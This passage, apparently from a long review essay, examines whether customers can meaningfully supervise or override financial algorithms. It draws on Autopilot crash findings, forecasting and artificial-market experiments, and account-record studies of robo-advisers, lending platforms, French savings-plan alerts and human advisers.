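A supervisor can still deserve some of the blame. In the Autopilot crashes, a driver who could see a hazard for ten seconds but failed to react had a real chance to avoid it. The idea of a moral crumple zone better fits the eight crashes where the hazard was visible for less than two seconds, although NHTSA thought an attentive driver could have made even some of those less severe. NHTSA also held the design responsible, calling Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with a system they could use very freely.

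An override can put a bank customer in the same position. If an app asks the customer to tap "approve" on a list of trades they cannot evaluate, the company has a record of consent but no evidence that anyone checked the trades.

### Five differences between a car and an account

Finance usually allows hours or days to react, while driving allows seconds. A customer can spend half an hour finding out what the system has been doing, which is the preparation Bainbridge's operators needed. Customers can also do this check once a month, so the research on continuous watching applies much less to them. But the Autopilot crashes show that more time doesn't help someone who isn't looking, and an instant payment may leave a customer less time to react than a driver has when a truck crosses the road.

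Nobody can undo a crash, but a customer can usually reverse a $600 stock sale a week later at a modest cost, so checking afterwards is reasonable for many investment decisions. Checking afterwards is much less useful for a transfer to a fraudster, because the money may already be gone.

Reversibility also affects what should happen when the customer stops responding. A car can slow down and stop, but no single response is safe for every financial service. Pausing rebalancing for a week is harmless in most cases, while pausing bill payments could lead to late fees or a missed mortgage payment.

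The comparison with cars is weakest when it comes to how visible errors are. Suppose a portfolio earns, on average, one percentage point a year less than a fair benchmark, and the gap varies from year to year with a standard deviation of three points. The shortfall would take 36 years to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out bad luck. Over that time, $10,000 would grow to about $57,900 at 5% a year, compared with $81,500 at 6%. The customer could have fixed the problem at any time, but had no clear sign of it from the returns.

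Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it, as Bainbridge warned. If an app moves money from savings whenever a checking account runs low, the customer may not notice that they are overspending until the savings are gone. Showing them the cause directly, such as the fee they pay or how often the app has drawn on their savings, would help. Regulators can also find patterns by pooling cases, as NHTSA did with crashes. Pooling works well for overdrafts and wrong charges but less well for poor returns, because luck affects thousands of accounts following the same strategy in the same way.

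Supervisors differ in how well they can judge an automated decision. Most drivers can tell that a car should not hit a truck. Many customers use a robo-adviser because they don't know how to choose a portfolio, so asking them to approve its trades gives them Bainbridge's impossible task. They can better judge whether the system's data includes an upcoming tuition bill. A lender's staff may have the training to judge a loan decision, although professionals can show automation bias too.

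Customers could learn to tap through approval prompts at least as easily as drivers learned to nudge the wheel to silence a reminder, and neither action proves that the person understood the decision. Even proof that a customer had read the details would not be enough, since the drivers who crashed in Victor's study were looking straight at the obstacle they hit.

Drivers risk their own lives and still let their attention wander, so having their own money at stake probably won't keep customers watching their accounts either. Drivers also put passengers and pedestrians at risk, which gives the public a strong reason to insist on supervision. In a robo-adviser account, the customer bears most of the loss, so it is easier to argue that they should be free to leave the account unwatched. But the provider still collects its fee while a poor portfolio goes unnoticed. When a lender wrongly refuses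 a loan, the applicant suffers for a mistake that the lender's staff were supposed to catch.

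## Controlled experiments: investors who can override an algorithm

Driving studies measure how often people miss a machine's errors. They provide less evidence on how many of the machine's good decisions people make worse, or how many people would refuse to use it if they couldn't step in. Researchers can measure both in a forecasting game or an artificial market, because they know what the best decision was each time.

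Both numbers matter for the performance–control trade-off, because letting investors override an algorithm is worthwhile only if it attracts enough of them to make up for the damage each does by overriding. Some experiments met this condition, while others fell far short.

### How little control is enough

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, tested whether giving people some control would reduce algorithm aversion. The researchers asked 288 people to forecast how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants had nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a model's forecasts, which the researchers told them were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

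One group had to choose between relying entirely on the model and not using it, and only 32% chose the model. In another group, participants who chose the model could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. This second group made smaller errors and earned more because more of its members used the model. Those who used it moved its forecasts by less than five percentiles on average.

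Dietvorst and colleagues then varied the limit in an experiment with 816 people. When people could make no adjustments, 47% accepted the model. Acceptance was 71% with a limit of 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of five and 68% with a limit of two.

The model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so someone who moved every forecast two percentiles in the right direction would still have been off by at least 15.5. Because the bonus fell by 10 cents for every five percentiles of error, and both figures fall in the same five-percentile band, even perfect adjustments would typically have earned nothing extra. Perfect use of a 10-percentile limit could have doubled the bonus. If people had wanted control in order to correct the model, far fewer should have accepted it with the two-percentile limit. The option seems to have worked by reassuring people, since having it raised uptake and its usefulness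 barely mattered.

The reassurance helped these participants because it led them to use a model that beat their own judgement. A company could also use token control to sell a poor algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people might not accept a much less accurate model, so it is unclear how well this would work.

Giving people more freedom to change a model's forecasts can cancel the benefit of getting more people to use it. In another of their experiments, 1,040 people ranked American states by number of airline passengers. When participants could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts with any number, acceptance rose from 47% to 77%, but the group's forecasts were no more accurate on average. Some of those who accepted the model made large changes to its forecasts, and those who still refused it forecast especially badly.

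A cap on the size of each change seems to avoid this problem. In a final experiment, participants made ten forecasts by an assigned method, saw their results, and chose a method for ten more. In the second round, those who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who used its forecasts unchanged (18.2). Those who chose unlimited adjustment were off by 20.3, and those who used only their own forecasts by 24.5. Because participants chose their own methods, some of the gap may reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

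A robo-adviser could copy the cap by letting customers shift a 60% stock target by only a few percentage points. But the cap would also stop a customer who needs to move a large sum to pay a tuition bill due in March. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments improved forecasts but their small ones did not. A cap is therefore a good rule when customers are guessing, but it also blocks useful changes by customers who have information the software lacks.

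In the final experiment, control also made people more forgiving. Participants who had to use the model unchanged became less satisfied with it after seeing its errors. Those who could adjust it did not, even though their forecasts were slightly worse. For a robo-adviser, this could keep customers from abandoning a sound strategy after a bad month. It could also reduce the pressure on providers to perform well, because customers who helped make the decisions may be slower to blame the provider and leave.

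### Control compared with explanations and returns

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in a different task. The preregistered experiment asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals, which averaged 190, and offered them a model that was off by about 80. Among participants who could not change the model's predictions, 51.1% chose to use it. Among those who could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use it, and the group's average error fell from 128 bikes to 110.

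Overriding the model sometimes helped in this experiment. Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. Some people can evidently improve on a model's predictions, at least in a task where they have some sense of how rain and rush hour affect demand.

Bohlen and colleagues also showed half the participants charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day. Acceptance was 63.9% with the charts and 60.2% without them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The charts may have improved accuracy slightly, but the researchers estimate that reliably detecting such a small effect would have required about 1,300 participants. They cite Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) for another way to reduce algorithm aversion, letting people choose which algorithm the designers train.

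Control matters much less to people when they can see how much return they would give up for it. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked 211 British adults to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income through either an algorithm or a human expert. Each option had an expected return of 3% or 21%, and gave participants either the final say over the investment (advice only) or no say (locked execution).

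Participants showed no clear preference for the human or the machine. Raising the algorithm's return from 3% to 21% moved their preference towards it by 2.4 points on a seven-point scale, while adding control moved it by half a point. The choice was hypothetical, however, and the gap in returns was very large. Schaap and Bosse ran two further experiments, one with £1 of real money to invest, and concluded that how people weigh control against benefits depends on the context.

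These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants knew the model's average error but not their own, so they could not tell what they would lose by refusing the model. Robo-advisers' customers are usually in the same position. They might value the override less if their provider told them how much money their overrides had cost them.

### Three weeks on an artificial stock market

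Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, ran an artificial stock market for three weeks with 409 participants, most of them students at the University of Pisa. The figures below come from this working paper, which preceded a 2025 journal article.

Participants could trade three fictitious stocks three times a day, holding at most one share of each. They traded alone for one week and with an algorithm for another, in either order, and then chose whether to use the algorithm in the third week. The value of their portfolio at the end of one randomly chosen week determined their pay.

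Each stock was in either a good state, in which its price rose 70% of the time, or a bad state, in which it fell 70% of the time. It had an 80% chance of staying in the same state from one round to the next. A stock that had just risen was therefore probably in a good state, so the best simple rule was to hold stocks that had just risen and sell those that had just fallen.

Many investors show the *disposition effect*, the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. Gaudeul and Giannetti measured it by subtracting the share of losing positions a person sold from the share of winning positions they sold. Someone who sells 30% of winners and 20% of losers scores 0.10. Participants trading alone in the first week averaged 0.088.

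The researchers tested a strong algorithm, which estimated the probability that each stock was in a bad state and traded accordingly, and a weak one, which never traded. Each algorithm took over in every second round. Some participants could override their algorithm and others could not. The trading score in the table is 1 for someone who always makes the best decision, −1 for someone who always does the opposite, and 0 for someone who never trades.

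| Algorithm | Version | Trading score in week 1 | Override rate in week 1 | Adoption in week 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Trading alone | 0.019 | – | – |
| Strong | Locked | 0.554 | – | 39.6% |
| Strong | Overridable | 0.320 | 21.9% | 43.4% |
| Weak | Locked | 0.132 | – | 27.4% |
| Weak | Overridable | 0.166 | 12.0% | 37.0% |

Participants overrode 21.9% of the strong algorithm's decisions and 12.0% of the weak one's. They would have done better by leaving the strong algorithm alone and overriding the weak one often. Gaudeul and Giannetti point out that the strong algorithm traded more than participants did on their own, and the weak one traded less. Participants used the override to move back towards their own habits, which the algorithm was meant to correct.

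Participants couldn't easily learn this from their results. Suppose a stock is in a good state. After a rise, the strong algorithm holds it, and the price rises again 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). After a misleading fall, the algorithm sells, which is right only 38% of the time. Because 70% of moves in the good state are rises, the algorithm is right 0.7 × 62% + 0.3 × 38% = 54.8% of the time. The figure is the same for the bad state.

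A person who always did the opposite of the algorithm would still have been right 45.2% of the time, so nearly half of all bad overrides would have seemed to work. The algorithm made about 30 decisions in a week, and over so few decisions, luck typically shifts the success rate by about nine percentage points, almost twice the strong algorithm's advantage over doing nothing.

Participants based their decisions on this luck anyway. Of the quarter who had been least successful when trading alone, 46% adopted an algorithm in the third week, compared with 31% of the most successful quarter. Participants were also less likely to keep an algorithm that had been unlucky. Those with a stronger disposition effect had the most to gain from help but were somewhat less likely to accept it.

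Overall, only 36.7% of participants chose to use an algorithm in the third week. Of those who declined, 40% said their main reason was that they wanted to keep control, 25% thought the algorithm made their results worse, and 18% said they enjoyed trading. Declining for enjoyment seems reasonable when only a few euros are at stake.

### Weighing adoption against damage

Gaudeul and Giannetti conclude that letting people override an algorithm increases adoption while still improving their trading, and they recommend it as a simple way to reduce algorithm aversion. Their results support both effects, but whether a provider should offer an override depends on how the two combine.

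One way to combine adoption rates and scores is to average the scores of everyone offered the algorithm, including those who decline it. This calculation assigns adopters the score that participants achieved with that version and everyone else 0.019, the score for trading alone. For the strong algorithm, the locked version gives 0.396 × 0.554 + 0.604 × 0.019, or about 0.23, and the overridable version gives 0.434 × 0.320 + 0.566 × 0.019, or about 0.15. Locking the strong algorithm is therefore better on average, even though slightly fewer people accept it. For the weak algorithm, the locked version gives about 0.05 and the overridable version about 0.07.

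The override cut the benefit of using the strong algorithm, compared with trading alone, by 44%. Adoption would have had to rise from 39.6% to about 70% to offset this loss, but it rose only to 43.4%. The weak algorithm gave investors little good advice to override, so almost any increase in adoption was worthwhile. This fits the theory that an override becomes less valuable as the system improves.

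The forecasting experiments came out differently from the one in Pisa because letting people adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles more than doubled acceptance, from 32% to 76%, while the cap kept their changes small. A provider that wants the benefit of control without the damage should probably copy this arrangement rather than the one in Pisa.

These combined scores are only an illustration. The trading scores come from the first week, when participants had to use the version they were given, and people who choose an algorithm may override it less. Each score is also based on only about 50 people. The 3.8-point difference in adoption of the strong algorithm has a standard error of about seven points, so the true difference could easily be zero. But even an 18-point difference, near the top of the plausible range, would leave adoption far below 70%.

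The order of the weeks mattered too. Among participants who had tried the strong algorithm just before choosing, adoption was 50.0% for the overridable version and 41.2% for the other. Among those who had tried it a week earlier, adoption was 37.8% for both. An override may appeal most when people remember wanting one, so a company might gain less than it expects by advertising one to new customers on its sign-up page.

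### Ten weeks with £50

Much of the damage in the Pisa experiment came from frequent trading. Participants bought or sold in well over half of all rounds. Real investors often do nothing for months, so their results may depend more on whether the algorithm only gives advice or carries out trades by default.

Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, ran a ten-week experiment in Britain. They gave 742 investors £50 each in experimental money and let them rearrange their portfolios once a week. At the end, they picked 100 investors at random and paid each one the value of their portfolio.

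One group invested unaided, another had advice only, and a third had default execution with a weekly chance to override. Lambrecht and colleagues call this third arrangement "hard", but Gaudeul and Giannetti use that word for an algorithm that nobody can override. The two papers therefore tested different things under the same label.

The market had four assets. Asset A was like cash during very high inflation and lost 10% every week. Of three equally likely outcomes, one made Asset B return 280% of the money invested and the other two made it return 10%. Asset C had the same possible returns, but a different outcome produced the 280%, so holding equal amounts of B and C reduced the risk.

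Nobody had a good reason to buy asset D, because a mix of 40% A, 30% B and 30% C returned more in every outcome. The mix returned 123% in two outcomes and 42% in the third, while D returned 120% and 36%. But D looked attractive beside any other single asset, and one participant emailed the researchers to say that D was clearly the most attractive choice and that they would be "overruling the bot".

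### What a bad portfolio costs

Lambrecht and colleagues judged investors by the *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount that a person would value as much as a gamble. They did not use profits because a cautious person may reasonably give up some expected profit for safety. For example, a coin toss that pays £40 or £90 has an average payout of £65, but its certainty equivalent for a moderately cautious person might be £60.

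Before the market opened, each participant chose one of five lotteries, ranging from a sure payment to a large gamble. The researchers used this choice to estimate how much risk the person liked. They could then work out the best portfolio for that person each week, which the algorithm also recommended. This let them compare its certainty equivalent with that of the portfolio the person held.

Small weekly mistakes compound because the certainty equivalents multiply. Suppose the best portfolio has a certainty equivalent of 95p per pound each week and an investor's own portfolio has one of 92p. Over ten weeks, the £50 is worth £29.94 with the best portfolio and £21.72 with the investor's own, a loss of £8.22.

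The table gives the results. The expected loss is the gap in certainty equivalents over the whole ten weeks.

| Measure | Unaided | Advice only | Default execution with override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |
| Rebalancing in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Correct balance of B and C | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Share of money in D, weeks 7–10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
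| Investors holding only A in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Investors visiting the site in week 10 | 36% | 42% | 56% |

Advice alone saved the average investor £4.63, and carrying it out by default saved another £2.82. Both groups received the same advice, so the second saving came from what happened when investors did nothing. Many people in the advice-only group did nothing and were left with an outdated portfolio, whereas investors who did nothing under default execution got the recommended one. Similar inertia keeps savers in pension plans that enrol them automatically.

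The researchers defined the algorithm's choice as the best one, so a locked version would have had an expected loss of zero, and by their measure the full £2.55 is the cost of the override. In about 10% of weeks, investors in this group used the override to move to a worse portfolio. They still kept about three-quarters of the £10.00 that the algorithm could have saved them, while participants in Pisa kept 56% of the strong algorithm's benefit. The scores measure different things, but one likely reason for the gap is that these investors were asked to act once a week and had fewer chances to interfere than the Pisa participants, who were asked three times a day.

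Investors still paid attention under default execution. They visited the site more often than the others, and about 66% of them came to check their portfolio or confirm the algorithm's choice. The other 34% came to deviate from it. The algorithm was making no mistakes, so careful supervision alone should have led to few overrides.

Investors under default execution moved further from the recommended portfolio after weeks in which all the risky assets lost money. The advice-only group showed no clear change. This agrees with what Capponi and colleagues expected about clients and extreme returns. The outcomes were independent from week to week, so a loss was no reason to expect another. Lambrecht and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, and they can't tell whether regret caused the change.

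Promising people an algorithm did not increase sign-ups. About 80% of those invited signed up in each group, whether they expected to invest alone, with advice or with default execution. The experiment can't show whether an override attracts people, because every group kept full control, so there was no version without an override to compare.

### When the benchmark may be wrong

In the British experiment, what counted as a mistake depended on the investor's single choice among five lotteries. An investor who kept everything in asset A for ten weeks would end up with £17.43. If they had chosen the riskiest lottery, the researchers' method would treat them as indifferent to risk and value their best strategy at £50, so holding only A would count as a loss of £32.57. If they had chosen the second-safest lottery, their best strategy would be worth about £18.25, and the loss would be less than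 £1.

People don't always take the same risks when gambling a dollar or two as when investing £50. Some of the investors who overrode the algorithm may therefore have been correcting a bad estimate of their risk preferences, which the experiment would count as a loss. The purchases of asset D are stronger evidence of error, because D was a poor choice whatever the investor's attitude to risk.

This problem is larger outside the laboratory, where nobody knows the best portfolio for a customer. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) ran a randomised trial with customers of a large French robo-adviser. The company asks new customers about their finances, plans and attitude to risk, and recommends one of nine portfolios. The safest holds 15% stocks and the riskiest holds 100%. Customers can accept the recommendation or open a menu and choose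 another portfolio.

Half of the customers also saw a chart explaining their recommendation. It showed the typical investment horizon, financial capacity and attitude to risk of people with the same recommended portfolio. Across 4,645 contracts, customers accepted the recommendation 55.26% of the time with the chart and 54.63% without it. Given the size of the trial, the chart is unlikely to have raised acceptance by more than about four percentage points. The researchers did not register their plan in advance, but selective analysis would be unlikely to produce a difference this close to zero.

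The chart described other people, so it gave customers little help in deciding whether the software had assessed their own situation incorrectly. Acceptance is also a poor measure of whether an explanation helps people review recommendations, because a good explanation should make them more likely to accept suitable ones and reject unsuitable ones, and these two effects could cancel out. The trial included only people who signed a contract, so it can't show whether the chart made others more or less likely to join.

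In about 45% of cases, customers chose a different portfolio from the menu instead of the recommended one, far more often than people tend to expect of financial customers. Changing the recommendation took only a few taps, at a moment when the customer was already making a decision. Of the 2,093 changes, 1,645 were towards more risk, and many customers went straight to the all-stock portfolio. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suggest that many of them had already decided what they wanted.

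Those customers may have been overconfident, or they may have been young savers with decades to invest and good reason to hold more stocks. The trial didn't follow their returns, and even a few years of returns would not show which explanation was right. Customers on phones accepted the recommendation more often than those on computers, and first-time users accepted it more often than returning users. They could have trusted it more or scrutinized it less.

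### Small stakes and young investors

Lambrecht and colleagues paid 100 of their investors an average of £20.38, so an investor could expect about £2.75 for ten weeks of decisions. Participants in Pisa earned €17.80 on average, including €5 for turning up. People with their retirement savings at stake would have more reason to check the algorithm's work, but also to panic when the market fell. The experiments can't establish which would matter more, so their override rates are a poor guide to the rates in real accounts.

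The participants in Pisa were 25 years old on average. Gaudeul and Giannetti argue that young people are a good group to study because they have little experience and are comfortable with automation, and that differences between versions of the algorithm should appear in other groups too. Their argument is plausible for the wish to keep control, which also appeared in samples with an average age in the thirties. It is less convincing for the quality of overrides, because a 58-year-old who is about to lose a job knows something important that the software may not, while the participants in Pisa had no such information about the fictitious stocks.

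The experiments also gave participants few chances to use an override well. In both market experiments, the main algorithm followed the best available strategy and never broke down, so the results show how often people spoiled sound decisions but not how often they would catch a serious fault. None of the algorithms overdrew a participant's checking account, as Hello Digit's did, and investors who rejected 22% of good trades might still have noticed an error of that kind.

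## Account records: investors who can switch the algorithm off

Providers' account records cover people investing their own savings, often for years, with much more at stake than in the experiments. But these people usually choose whether to use an algorithm and when to interfere with it, so those who interfere may differ from those who don't in ways that aren't recorded.

### A switch on a lending platform

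Peer-to-peer platforms let individuals lend money to strangers online. A lender may have hundreds of loan requests to choose from, each with its own interest rate and risk of default. In April 2015, a large Chinese platform added a free robo-adviser that estimated the risk of each loan and bid on those that suited the lender's risk tolerance. Lenders could turn it on with a button and turn it off at any time. They could also choose loans by hand. If a borrower defaulted, the lender bore the loss.

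Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, studied the full lending history of 4,374 randomly chosen lenders from January 2015 to June 2016. The average lender was 38 years old and lent 138,555 renminbi (about $22,000 at the time). Of these lenders, 63% used the robo-adviser at least once.

Lenders who had seen more of their own loans default were less likely to try the robo-adviser. Among the roughly 1,000 lenders who were active before the launch, those with twice as many defaults had about 29% lower odds of trying it in its first month. Ge and colleagues suggest that defaults made the whole market look risky, so these lenders preferred to rely on their own judgement. In the Pisa experiment, by contrast, the least successful traders were the most likely to adopt an algorithm.

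Lenders who had adopted the robo-adviser used it for a smaller share of their loans in the month after its loans produced more defaults, and for a larger share in the month after their own choices produced more defaults. Defaults from two months earlier made no clear difference.

On average, lenders reacted only slightly to defaults. A doubling of defaults on loans the robo-adviser chose reduced its share of a lender's new loans by about one percentage point, and a doubling of defaults on loans the lender chose raised that share by nearly two. Ge and colleagues describe a much stronger reaction in their text, a 1.4% fall in use for each 1% rise in defaults, but their regression uses the logarithm of defaults, which implies the smaller effect.

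Lenders didn't clearly respond to the robo-adviser's rate of return, which would have been a better guide. The platform's monthly report gave them the return and the number of defaults, but not the percentage of loans that had defaulted. Suppose a lender made 200 loans through the robo-adviser, of which four defaulted, and 20 by hand, of which two defaulted. The robo-adviser's default rate is 2% and the lender's is 10%, but the robo-adviser looks worse in the report because it has twice as many defaults.

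### Whether switching caused the losses

Lenders whose use of the robo-adviser varied more from month to month earned less. Ge and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in this variation cost the average lender nearly 235 renminbi a year, or less than 0.1% of the more than 350,000 renminbi lent.

The difference is larger between lenders who varied their use of the algorithm a lot and those who kept it steady. Ge and colleagues compared the fifth of lenders whose use varied most with the fifth whose use varied least, matching people with similar characteristics and investments. Among 134 matched lenders, the steady ones earned about 4.9% on their completed loans and the others about 4.2%. A stricter match left only 59 lenders and gave a gap of 1.2 percentage points, with weaker statistical support.

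Ge and colleagues conclude that it seems better to "let the algorithms do the work". However, their results suggest that bad luck could also explain the gap. A run of defaults lowers a lender's return and prompts the lender to change how much they use the robo-adviser, so frequent switchers could have lower returns even if switching did no harm. Matching lenders by age, experience and type of loan doesn't remove this problem, because two similar lenders can have different luck.

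It is also unclear how switching would cause losses. Turning off this robo-adviser changes only who picks the next loans, whereas someone who sells stocks after a crash may miss the recovery. Increasing the robo-adviser's share was associated with losses as much as reducing it was, which is odd if the problem was people abandoning a superior algorithm. In the same regressions, heavier use of the robo-adviser was associated with lower returns. At most, then, the regressions support using it steadily, not using it for everything.

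The study is better evidence of how people use an on–off switch than of what using it costs them. The platform could have measured that cost by making randomly chosen lenders wait a month before a change took effect.

### Alerts in French savings plans

A provider can also let customers review the algorithm's proposals one at a time. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied an early example, a portfolio tool at an Indian brokerage that proposed trades for customers to accept. Bianchi and Brière (2024) report in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* that the tool benefited poorly diversified investors by leading them to hold more stocks, but did not benefit those who were already diversified. Even after a good proposal corrects a portfolio, the customer still has to manage it as markets move.

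Bianchi and Brière studied a robo-adviser that a large asset manager began offering in French employee savings plans in August 2017. Many French employers pay part of their staff's compensation into these plans, where employees divide the money among a set of funds. The employee answers questions about their finances and attitude to risk, and the robo-adviser proposes a mix of funds, which it puts in place if the employee accepts. If the portfolio later drifts too far from this target, the robo-adviser emails the employee and suggests logging in to see the trades that would return the portfolio to the target. It makes these trades only if the employee agrees.

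By November 2018, employers had offered the service to 646,884 employees. About 190,000 had started signing up, but only 14,635, or 2.3% of those offered it, had subscribed. Leaving employees in control was evidently not enough to make the service popular, although they also had to pay a fee for it.

Subscribers logged in about 0.28 more times a month than before, compared with an average of one login a month. The increase was smaller but still clear after the month in which they signed up. This goes against the worry that people stop paying attention once an algorithm is helping them. But this algorithm needed their agreement to do anything, so they had more reason to log in.

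Subscribers rebalanced in about 44% of the months in which they received an alert. When they rebalanced, they followed the robo-adviser's proposal about 85% of the time. The gap between their actual and target share of stocks averaged 6.2 percentage points at the time of an alert, and the alerts reduced the gap by about four points relative to a comparison group.

Subscribers had chosen the service, so they might have taken more interest in their savings even without it. Bianchi and Brière therefore compared them mainly with people who had started signing up and then declined. The researchers knew the rule that triggered the alerts, so they could work out when these people would have received one. Both groups behaved similarly before the actual or hypothetical alert. After it, subscribers moved towards their target, while the decliners who rebalanced tended to move further from theirs, perhaps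 because they were buying assets that had recently risen.

This comparison is stronger than one based on sign-up date, because market moves trigger the alerts and investors don't choose their timing. Results for logins, trading and returns were similar when the comparison group was employees who had ignored the service or whose employers didn't offer it. These comparisons still don't fully replace random assignment, because people who pay for alerts are probably more willing than others to act on them.

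### Why people acted on the alerts

Subscribers sometimes received another email, which asked them to complete a questionnaire that regulators require. This email did not bring their portfolios closer to the target and, if anything, moved them slightly further away. So reminding people that they have an account is not enough. The rebalancing alert worked better because it reported a specific problem and led to a proposal for fixing it.

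The design also made the decision easy for customers. They had already accepted the target portfolio, so they only had to decide whether they still wanted it, without forecasting the market or choosing between funds. The alert gave them a chance to notice if they now needed the money for something else. Rebalancing had no transaction fee, and the robo-adviser made the trades.

Subscribers received an alert in 8.6% of months, or about once a year. Responding to an annual email is much less likely to become a reflex than nudging the wheel was for the Tesla drivers. But the French study doesn't compare alert frequencies, so it can't show how many alerts would be too many.

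### What the alerts were worth

After subscribing, investors earned about 2.6 percentage points more a year than the comparison group, a large gain when the average return was 3%. Some of the gain came from the new portfolio they accepted at the start, which held more stocks. To isolate the effect of later rebalancing, Bianchi and Brière compared subscribers with 1,295 people who had declined the service but whose share of stocks was already close to what it recommended. Subscribers still earned about 1.2 points more a year.

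Bianchi and Brière also estimated what subscribers would have earned if the robo-adviser had rebalanced automatically at every alert. The table applies the cumulative returns from September 2017 to June 2021 to a €10,000 investment.

| Group | Value of €10,000 in June 2021 |
| --- | --- |
| Declined the service, but held a similar portfolio | €10,703 |
| Subscribed and decided on each alert | €11,261 |
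| Subscribed, if every alert had led to automatic rebalancing | €11,285 |

Subscribers gave up only €24 by keeping the final say, which is the best evidence so far that a review option can work. Bianchi and Brière conclude that the average financial cost of letting investors keep control is not large.

However, the gains in the table are hard to reconcile. Subscribers lost almost nothing by ignoring more than half of their alerts, but supposedly earned hundreds of euros by acting on the rest. If returning to the target is so valuable, ignoring an alert should be costly. This may be partly because the estimate for automatic rebalancing includes the effect of each decision only over the following month, so it probably misses some of the cost of ignoring an alert. Subscribers may also have differed from the people who declined in ways that raised their returns.

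The 1.2-point gain also looks large because an alert moved only about 4% of the portfolio into or out of stocks. For that to add 1.2 points over a year, stocks would have to do about 30 points better or worse than the alternative, which happened after the crash of early 2020 but is rare. Bianchi and Brière note that if they assume expected returns stay constant over time, the service's total benefit falls from 2.6 points a year to between 0.5 and 1. The evidence that alerts changed behaviour is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how much money they made people.

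The cost of control also varies widely between investors, though it is small on average. Automatic rebalancing would have raised returns by 4.1 points a year for those in the top 1% and lowered them by 8.7 points for those at the other extreme. Some of these investors may have had good reasons for ignoring the alerts, and others were probably just lucky or unlucky.

### Ignoring the algorithm in a falling market

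The French subscribers were least likely to act when markets fell. In the bear markets of October to December 2018 and February to March 2020, they rebalanced after 22.5% of alerts, compared with 48% at other times. Following an alert after a crash generally means buying stocks that have just lost money.

Investors who rebalanced during these falls followed the robo-adviser's proposal about as often as usual. The main change was that more investors did nothing. Executing the proposal by default would have bought stocks for them unless they overrode it. In the ten-week British experiment, investors also moved further from the algorithm's portfolio after weeks in which every risky asset lost money.

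Selling everything in a crash is more harmful than doing nothing, and a service that asks customers for a decision during one could prompt some of them to sell. The French results are reassuring on this point, but they come from savings plans that locked most of the money in for five years or until retirement. Employees could move money between funds but usually couldn't withdraw it, whereas customers of an ordinary robo-adviser can withdraw everything.

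### Advisers who keep clients from leaving

A large American service gave its clients both an automated portfolio and a human adviser to talk to. *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) covers about 50,000 of its clients between 2014 and 2018. Their average age was about 65, and they had an average of $758,378 in the service. An early version of the study, *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), identifies the service as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services. Greig works for Vanguard.

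An algorithm chose and managed the portfolios. The advisers explained them, helped with matters such as tax and debt, and tried to calm worried clients. The service assigned each client to an adviser who had time for a first call, regardless of how good that adviser was at keeping clients. This was close to random assignment, so the researchers could compare similar people with different advisers.

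For each client, Greig and colleagues measured how many of the adviser's other clients had stayed, then split the advisers into a high-retention half and a low-retention half. If they had counted the client's own decision, anyone who quit would automatically have lowered their adviser's measured retention. After three years, 9.4% of clients with high-retention advisers had left, compared with 13.2% of those with low-retention advisers.

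The advisers had no detectable effect on clients' portfolios or returns, so high-retention advisers were not keeping clients by choosing better investments. The monthly quit rates show that advisers had the largest effect on retention when clients had been losing money.

| Client's average return since joining | Low-retention adviser | High-retention adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 0.44% | 0.33% |
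| Negative | 0.62% | 0.43% |

Even among clients who had lost money and had a low-retention adviser, more than 99% stayed each month. Robo-adviser clients with human support evidently don't leave in large numbers whenever returns turn negative. But the study ends in 2018, before the crash of 2020 and before 2022, when stocks and bonds fell together and holding both gave investors less protection. Its clients were also older and wealthier than most.

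High-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for the others. Most of the extra time came from meetings the adviser arranged. In falling markets, though, low-retention advisers had more contact with their clients than high-retention advisers did. Greig and colleagues suggest that reassurance works better when the client trusted the service before the fall, and that it may be too late once a worried client calls.

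When explaining why they left, clients of low-retention advisers more often said they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the investment method, while clients of high-retention advisers more often mentioned costs and performance. If high-retention advisers had been talking clients out of every doubt, those clients would probably have complained less about fees. Clients who leave over fees also give the provider a clear reason to lower them.

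### What the reassurance is worth

Greig and colleagues use a structural model, a mathematical description of how clients decide whether to stay, to work out why some advisers keep more clients than others. Clients in the model don't know how much better the service's returns will be than their own, so they start with an estimate, held with some degree of confidence, and revise it each month as returns come in. They also get a monthly benefit or annoyance from being in the service, separate from returns. They become more likely to quit as the total benefit they expect from staying falls.

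The two parts of the model produce different patterns of quitting in the data. A client with little confidence revises their estimate sharply after a bad month, so they are much more likely to quit after losses. A client who gets little ongoing benefit is more likely to quit whatever the returns. Greig and colleagues chose the values that best matched how many clients stayed over their first 15 months, separately for each type of adviser and for good and bad returns.

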